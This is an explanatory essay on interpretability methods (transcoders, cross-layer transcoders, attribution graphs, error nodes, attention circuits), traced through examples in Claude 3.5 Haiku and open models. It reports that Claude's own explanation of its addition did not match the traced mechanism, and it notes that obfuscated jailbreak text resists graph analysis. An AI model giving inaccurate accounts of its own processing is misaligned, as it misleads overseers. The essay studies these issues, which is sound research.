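SAEs describe only the activations on either side of an MLP layer, so any path from a feature before the layer to one after it still runs through the layer's original neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 9,216 neurons in each MLP layer.

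For a standard MLP layer, leaving out normalisation, the slope between an earlier feature $u$ and an active later feature $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial u} = e_v^\top\, W_2\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 h + b_1)\big)\,W_1\, d_u$$

where $d_u$ is the direction that $u$ writes and $e_v$ is the encoder row of $v$. With ReLU, each entry of $\sigma'$ is 1 if that neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The weights are the same for every input, but which neurons are on depends on everything else in the text.

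For example, suppose $u$ feeds equally into neurons A and B, and $v$ adds A's output and subtracts B's. If the rest of the text has switched on only A, raising $u$ by 1 raises $v$ by 1. If only B is on, $v$ falls by 1, and if both are on, $v$ doesn't change. The edge is therefore +1, −1 or 0 depending on the text, and its average over many texts might be zero even though the connection matters in most of them.

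Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on one input, helps activate a feature after the MLP layer. You can't tell from that input alone whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, likewise conclude that edges through an MLP layer can only be approximations that hold for small changes around a given input. Both teams used transcoders, which replace the layer, to avoid this problem.

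Another approach is to look for dependencies across many inputs without computing gradients. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record feature activations on a dataset and use sparse regression to find the earlier features that best predict each later one. This takes much less computation and gives one circuit per task. They aim only to identify the strongest dependencies, not to measure the causal effect of each edge, and features that respond to the same word can predict each other without any causal influence.

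### Do the same features recur across a task?

A circuit for a whole task is most useful if roughly the same features matter on each prompt, and if they matter less for other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity, and test for both on six tasks, including two-digit addition, logic and science questions.

A prompt's circuit consists of the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the circuits for its 1,000 prompts. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when other tasks' circuits are removed.

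Most of the study concerns neurons and larger components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) in five models, but Li and Subramani repeated it in an appendix with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. They used an SAE on the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, with 425,984 features in total, and held the error terms fixed.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Consistency | Specificity (share of baseline accuracy) |
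|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Large components recur on almost every prompt, but they are just as important for other tasks. SAE features are about as specific as neurons and somewhat more consistent, mainly because of the addition task, where their consistency was 41%, compared with 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 units rather than 2,242. Even so, more than four-fifths of the features in a typical prompt's circuit did not belong to the circuit for the task. A dictionary four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks where the team tried it.

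Shared features can give a misleading picture of how a model does a task. For example, given "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", the model should answer "Frodo". Removing the 256 features shared across such prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each individual prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

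The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. For attention heads and MLP layers, two gradient-based methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when the same method (integrated gradients) produced both. The SAE results come from a single model, and none of the tasks required long answers, so results might differ for larger models or harder tasks.

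### A replication on GPT-2-small

In a small project that David Udell describes on LessWrong, a team tried to explain complete predictions with the method of Marks and colleagues. They applied it to five prompts in GPT-2-small and looked at the feature with the largest effect on each prediction. They reasoned that if this last step did not explain the output, the rest of the graph could not either.

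Only two of the five features matched the predicted token. After "Copyright (C", the top feature promoted closing parentheses, and after "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". After a sentence about basketball ending in "Michael", it promoted surnames of people called Michael, which is close to the model's answer, "Jordan". The other two features were less close to the prediction. One of them, the top feature for "Make America Great", promoted capitalised transition words rather than "Again".

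Even in the two successful cases, the upstream edges showed which features were influential but explained little about why the model made its predictions. The strongest edges led back to features the team couldn't interpret and to a casual-exclamation feature that appeared in both graphs.

Five prompts in one old model are weak evidence against the method in general, and judging a graph by its single top feature is a strict test when many features contribute to an output. The team says Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders do better, citing the account of how Claude adds two-digit numbers, and suspects this is because their features span several layers. But the team did not run both methods on the same prompts, and Anthropic studied a different, far more capable model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spanning layers.

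## How does a replacement model turn features into causal paths?

An edge between two SAE features can change from one text to the next because the path between them runs through the neurons of an MLP layer. A transcoder can replace the layer, which takes those neurons out of the path. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input.

Others had suggested the idea before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to test it in detail and to trace circuits with it. For an input $x$ to the MLP layer, their transcoder computes

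$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises the SAE loss with a different target:

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

In a transcoder, a feature's encoder row $e_i$ helps determine which layer inputs activate the feature, and its decoder column $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the layer's output. Each feature is therefore one part of a proposed explanation of what the layer does.

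### Why transcoder features connect directly

Suppose every MLP layer has a transcoder. The residual stream is a running sum, to which each active feature $s$ adds $z_s d_s$. A later feature $t$ measures the stream along its encoder row $e_t$. Measuring a sum gives the same result as measuring each part and adding up, so, leaving out normalisation, the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ on the same token is

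$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The second factor depends only on the trained weights, so anyone can compute it without running the model, unlike the corresponding slope between SAE features.

The dependence on context now lies in which features are active. If the original layer responds differently to the same input in two contexts, the transcoder must use different features in each.

Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same calculation to the starting vectors of tokens, which shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, they could guess that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at any passages of text.

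This would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to understand than SAE features. To check, the team blindly judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, which is roughly a tie with samples this small.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference with automated labels. In one test, a language model used a feature's label to decide which passages activate that feature. On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active per token, its accuracy was 70.2% for SAE features and 78.7% for transcoder features. But putting the transcoder's output into Pythia-160M raised its prediction loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the 1.10% increase from the SAE's output.

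Paulo and colleagues trace this weakness to sparsity. When the input changes slightly, a transcoder with 32 active features can change its output along at most 32 directions, while an MLP layer can respond along many more. Their skip transcoder adds an ordinary linear map from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The sparse features then only have to account for what a linear map can't. In the same test, the skip transcoder cut the loss increase to 0.73% and raised label accuracy to 80.9%. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE.

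Better reconstruction has not clearly led to better circuits. In the joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues found that linear skip connections reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally did not let features account for more of the computation. They suspect that these connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. Skip connections were appealing partly because they can carry a feature's effect through several layers, but another design does this explicitly.

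### Letting one feature write to many layers

Transcoders trained separately on each layer tend to learn the same feature repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues built a graph from such transcoders for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and it contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They suggest this may happen because the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep amplifying it.

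A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain with one feature. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If $x_\ell$ is the stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, the features at that layer have activations

$$z_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x_\ell)$$

and the CLT's prediction of the MLP output $y_\ell$ adds up what the features at this layer and all earlier ones write there:

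$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,z_k$$

Anthropic trains all the layers together on a loss with two parts:

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $\|d_i^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors, and $c$ is a chosen constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so when the quantity in brackets doubles from 2 to 4, the penalty rises only from 0.96 to just under 1, whereas a penalty on the sum of activations would double. The tanh penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features, which largely avoids shrinkage. Including the decoder's length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, as fixing each column at length 1 does in an SAE.

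Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. Shorter paths are easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break them. But if the original model amplifies "Copenhagen" in seven stages, the CLT's single step hides those stages.

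The extra decoders also require a lot of compute. In a CLT with 17 layers, a feature in the first layer has 17 decoder vectors and one in the last layer has one, so the average is nine if features are spread evenly across layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

### Building a model that matches on one prompt

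The first step towards a circuit is to replace every MLP layer with its transcoder features and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The resulting replacement model runs on any prompt, but it only approximates the original. Small errors at one layer change the inputs to features at the next layer, and the errors build up. On prompts that the 18-layer model got right without being very confident, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

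To study one prompt more closely, researchers turn this into a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record, for every layer and token position, the part of the MLP output that the features miss:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$$

They then add each $\varepsilon_\ell$ back as a constant. In the finished graph, these constants appear as error nodes.

Next, researchers freeze the attention patterns. An attention head calculates how much weight each position should give to each earlier one, and applies a fixed matrix to the information it moves. The weights are a nonlinear function of the residual stream, so researchers replace them with the values recorded on this prompt. If a head gave the word "Digital" a weight of 0.8 in the original run, the weight stays at 0.8 whatever else changes. They do the same for normalisation, which divides the stream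 by a measure of its size. With that size fixed at its recorded value, normalisation only multiplies the stream by a constant.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Both start from the same token vectors, and frozen attention moves the same amounts between positions, so the first set of features receives the same input as the original first MLP layer. The features produce $\hat{y}_1$ and the error term adds $y_1 - \hat{y}_1$, so together they add $y_1$, as the original layer would. The next layer therefore also receives the same input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the output.

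The local model would match the original model exactly even if the dictionary had no features, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every MLP layer. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are steps in the original model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two models still agree when someone changes a feature.

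The error terms alone would make the outputs match. Researchers freeze attention and normalisation to make everything between one feature and the next linear, which leaves each feature's own threshold as the only nonlinearity.

### Computing an edge

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, the tokens of the prompt, error nodes and candidate output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them.

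An edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J_{\ell\to t}\; d_s^{\,\ell}$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder row. The sum covers the layers from the source's own up to the one just before the target's. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ carries a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at its own layer. At each layer along the way, the vector can stay where it is in the residual stream or move through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's matrix. $J$ adds up all such routes. It leaves out routes through other features, because those appear in the graph as paths with several edges.

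The edges into each target add up exactly to the value that is compared with the target's threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast these edges with those in the SAE feature circuits that Marks and colleagues built, which are gradient-based estimates. One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so the computation needed for a full graph grows with the number of active features.

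Here is a small case with two dimensions. Source 1 is on an earlier token, with activation 3 and decoder (1, 0.5). An attention head with a frozen weight of 0.8 carries its output to the target's position and, to keep things simple, makes no other change. Source 2 is on the same token as the target, with activation 2 and decoder (0, −0.5). The target has encoder (0.4, 1) and a threshold of 1.0, and an error node adds 0.3. The two feature edges are

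$$3 \times 0.8 \times (1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1) = 2.16$$

$$2 \times (0 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 1) = -1.0$$

With the error, the total is 2.16 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.46. This is above the threshold, so the target is active at 1.46. Removing one source at a time gives these results:

| Removed | Total input to the target | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Source 1 | −0.70 | 0 |
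| Source 2 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Error | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The target depends on source 1 and would fire more strongly without source 2. It would still fire without the error, but about a fifth less strongly, and that fifth has no known interpretation.

If source 1 is halved, its edge falls by 1.08, which leaves a total of 0.38. That is below the threshold of 1.0, so the target switches off and its activation falls by 1.46 rather than 1.08. The edges account exactly for why a feature is on in this run, but a large change can have effects that aren't proportional to them. These predictions also hold only in the local model, because removing source 1 in the original model might change the attention weight too.

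### Reducing the graph to something readable

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. In the small case, source 1 accounts for 62% of the target's input, source 2 for 29% and the error for 9%. If the target in turn accounts for half of the input to the predicted word, source 1's influence along that path is 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31.

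If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then ranks the remaining edges in a similar way and keeps those that account for 98% of the influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand, and the choice strongly affects how much of the graph a reader sees. A graph for another invented acronym has 55 nodes at the default 80% threshold and 236 at 95%.

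Because the method uses absolute values, influence here counts both promotion and suppression. A feature that promotes an answer along one path and suppresses it equally along another would rank highly, although removing it might change little.

Researchers then group the surviving features by hand into supernodes, as they did with the three "Digital" features. Depending on what matters for the prompt, the grouped features can be ones that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. Researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one group includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. In a catalogue this feature would look like a poor match for Jordan, but on this prompt it contributes to the same computation as the rest of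 the group.

So much freedom makes it easy to fit a story to a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore fix their labels and groups before measuring the results of any intervention. This prevents them from adjusting the groups to suit the results, although they still choose which prompts to present.

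### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Both Anthropic papers trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph shows two main parallel paths that meet near the end.

The magnitude path uses approximate values. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. In the last-digit path, which is exact, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number that ends in 9. That feature and the 6 from the other number activate the "6 + 9" feature, which the researchers had at first mislabelled "the sum ends in 5". The "6 + 9" feature then activates others that do represent a sum ending in 5.

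The rough estimate only needs to be accurate enough to choose among numbers that end in 5, and 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. In the last layers, the two paths together activate features for sums ending in 95, and these features promote the answer. The published account describes no step that corresponds to the school method of carrying the 1.

The "6 + 9" feature, or something like it, has to exist because a feature adds up its inputs and fires only when the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature received a separate contribution from each number's last digit and fired whenever the sum of the digits ended in 5. It would fire for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The same four contributions also make up the inputs for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so the combined total for each pair of problems is the same. If 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 are both above the threshold, at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 must be as well,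 and the feature would fire for a sum that doesn't end in 5. A single step therefore can't produce a general "ends in 5" feature. The model needs an intermediate layer of features for particular pairs of digits, like the entries in an addition table.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set each group of features to the negative of its original value, kept attention fixed, and measured the effects on later groups and the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the magnitude path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

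The same reasoning predicts 92 if the features for a number ending in 9 are suppressed, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that this kind of numerical reasoning should be treated with caution. Suppressing the magnitude features had the opposite effects, weakening the magnitude path and leaving the last-digit path unchanged. Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

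These results are good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately on this problem, but they don't show that the graph can predict exactly which wrong answer an intervention will produce. The changes in the answer are better evidence than the changes in the features, because the way researchers apply these interventions nearly guarantees the direct effects between features that the graph predicts.

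Studies using other methods partly agree. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues found a similar "bag of heuristics" in the neurons of other models, with some neurons tracking size and others tracking remainders. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix and seem to add them by a kind of trigonometry. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues cites this as a case where transcoders may "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features. If so, the addition table could partly result from describing a smooth computation with features that are either on or off.

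Claude's description of its method matched neither account. When asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer "95" in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

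### What a graph adds to a catalogue

A catalogue of every feature in the addition graph, listing the passages that activate each one most strongly and the words it promotes, would not show which features belong to separate paths or which ones supply input to others.

The "6 + 9" feature shows how much this can help with a confusing entry. In ordinary text it also fires on astronomical tables and academic citations, so someone with only the list of passages might well label it "citations and tables". One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature fires just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. The graph for this citation contains several of the same arithmetic features, along with others that represent when the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature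 with a "9 + 9" one, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

A graph can also show when a feature's role on a particular prompt differs from its usual effect. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer "9", which is the effect a catalogue would record. On this prompt they also feed later features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and features that recognise the type of expression favour this second use.

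The clearest example is a question with an unstated middle step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt activates features for Texas, but this alone does not show that the answer depends on them, since the model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found using the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

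This experiment goes further than the usual steering test, in which turning up a California feature might be expected to make a model mention California. Here the model named the capital of California, as it should if later steps take a state as input and look up its capital. This result could be predicted from the features' positions in the graph, not just from their labels. But the graph describes the replacement model, so its paths are hypotheses about Claude until experiments of this kind support them.

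### Open tools and models

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't check these graphs directly, but they can use the same method on open models. Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, a library that builds, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same tools in a browser. By the time of the joint report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs there.

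Version 0.5.0 of the library has ready-made transcoders for the following models, according to its page on a public index of Python software, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
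| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Gemma 3 needs an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory. Most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders, so their graphs tend to have the longer, more repetitive paths that cross-layer transcoders were meant to remove.

Training a new CLT is becoming easier. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released a library that trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. This CLT had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about a million in total. Training also needs activations from every layer, which would have taken up about 20 terabytes of storage for this run, but compression reduced that to about 4.

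Some groups have used the method on mechanisms that researchers already understood from other work, which is useful because they can compare the graph with an independent account of the circuit. For example, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained CLTs on GPT-2-small and tested them on the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year than the first.

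Others have begun to replace attention as well. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that are available for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. These graphs combine transcoders with a second set of sparse features that replace the attention layers. For each attention feature, the graph lists which features at the two positions caused one position to attend to the other. A standard attribution graph omits these causes because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

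## What does a traced graph leave out?

The error terms guarantee that a local replacement model matches the original on its prompt. Researchers can find out how much the features account for by running the replacement model without the error terms, or by measuring how much of a graph's influence comes from those terms.

### Running the features on their own

When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest CLT for the 18-layer model this way, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts.

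These were short passages from a public text dataset. The team kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80%. The upper limit removes tokens that are almost certain, such as the end of a stock phrase, which even a crude approximation would get right. Agreement would probably be higher than 50% on ordinary text, where these easy tokens are common. Matching the top token is also a coarse measure of error. If the original model gives one token a probability of 35% and another 33%, a tiny error can reverse their order, while a much larger error can leave the top token unchanged if it was far ahead.

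The CLT performs better when its layers are tested one at a time, with the original model's activations as input. In that test, its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. When features replace all the layers together, errors build up, and the CLT was not trained on inputs altered in this way.

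A finer measure is the KL divergence, which compares all the output probabilities and is zero when two models agree exactly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used it to compare transcoders with a replacement built from the model's own neurons. This replacement keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and corrects the result with a learned linear map, and some versions add further corrections. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two neuron-based versions, but their KL divergence was substantially higher than that of any of the neuron-based versions. Two replacements can therefore reconstruct each layer about equally well and still differ in how well they preserve the model's predictions.

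Comparisons of transcoders and SAEs have given mixed results. Shi and colleagues note that Dunefsky's team found transcoders as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2-small and two Pythia models, but that transcoders did worse on all six Gemma-2-2B layers compared in the results released with Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries.

### How much influence starts from the prompt

For a single graph, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Both start from edges rescaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Completeness is the share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score follows influence all the way back to where it starts:

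$$\text{replacement} = \frac{I_{tokens}}{I_{tokens} + I_{errors}}$$

where $I_{tokens}$ is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output and $I_{errors}$ is that of the error nodes.

Suppose a graph is a chain in which every node gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9 whatever the chain's length, but the replacement score falls as the chain gets longer, because error nodes contribute some of the influence at every step. With three steps from the token to the output, the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73. With eight steps, it is 0.43.

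This probably explains most of the difference between the two kinds of transcoder on one of the paper's examples, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both dictionaries have 10 million features in total:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length in the capital-city graphs gives 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, for the CLT and 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, for per-layer transcoders. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps at which errors can enter. Over a test set of 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change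 in method. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

A replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the features alone would get the answer right 61% of the time, and neither score measures whether the original model takes the same steps. The scores can also fall when output agreement improves. In the joint report by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders so that the model would give the right probabilities with every transcoder in place and no error terms. Output agreement improved, with KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The team had hoped that fine-tuning would make error nodes less important, and dropped the idea.

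Pruning removes more. To measure the cost, researchers treat the features they have pruned as errors and compute the scores again. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default pruning generally lowers completeness by about 20%. These are the results for the invented "International Advanced Security Group", which the model abbreviates:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
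| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes on this graph comes from errors or features the reader can't see. Graphs of larger models are also cut down before pruning starts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of Qwen3 models, traces inputs for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs don't fit well in memory.

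The simplified diagrams in the Anthropic papers leave out still more, and nobody has scored them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams are designed to omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem" in the addition example.

### Influence without a traceable source

Researchers can't trace an error node backwards because, unlike a feature, it has no encoder row that specifies which inputs produce it. Inputs affect it through all the layer's original neurons, which the transcoder was supposed to bypass.

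This matters most on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled letters and erratic capitals. Claude refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. The CLT had probably learned little about text like this. Many jailbreaks rely on strange text, which makes them harder to study with these graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

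The disruption that Marks and colleagues caused by removing residual-stream errors suggests that these errors are not mostly noise, which makes them a more serious problem. Removing the errors at MLP and attention outputs did much less damage. One likely reason is that the residual stream is a running sum, so an error there can contain information from every earlier layer that the SAE missed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

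The contents of the remainder are less clear. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of it to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Some errors may also be unfinished features. If a model builds up "plural subject" over several layers, an SAE trained on an early layer might not have a feature for the half-built version, which would remain in the error term until a later layer whose SAE has a feature for it. A bigger dictionary would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

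### Missing attention circuits

Even a graph without error nodes would omit part of the computation, because researchers freeze the attention patterns. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally ..." with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier name connect directly to features that promote "Sally" at the end. This shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that word rather than "visiting" or "sad".

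The model almost certainly predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt" by induction, which researchers had already found in much smaller models. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came next, which here was "Sally". Older methods could reveal this mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph, which omits it, could be seen as a step backwards.

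The team found the same gap in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the letter B next to 1945, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". They suspect that its main effect is on where the model attends, which the graph can't show. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

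### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, filled in part of the gap a few months later. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Leaving out normalisation and any adjustment for position, the score is

$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query), $x_k$ is the stream at a position it might attend to (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If an SAE writes both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

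$$s = \sum_{i,j} z^q_i\, z^k_j\,(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the head's matrix links them with strength 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. The pair adds nothing if either feature is off. With 100 features active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

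They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. Between transcoder features several layers apart, the number of possible routes grows exponentially. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can go through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which gives 13⁵ or about 370,000 combinations, even before counting the positions it could visit on the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting features only in adjacent layers. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

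$$z_s\,z_t\,(d_t^\top O_h V_h\,d_s)\,\alpha_h$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the matrix the head applies to what it moves, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for a first name with features for a title on "Aunt". They bring over the information that the previous word was "Aunt", so the position of "Sally" then carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because its position carries features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

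To test the second step, the team suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to decide where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads. This suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

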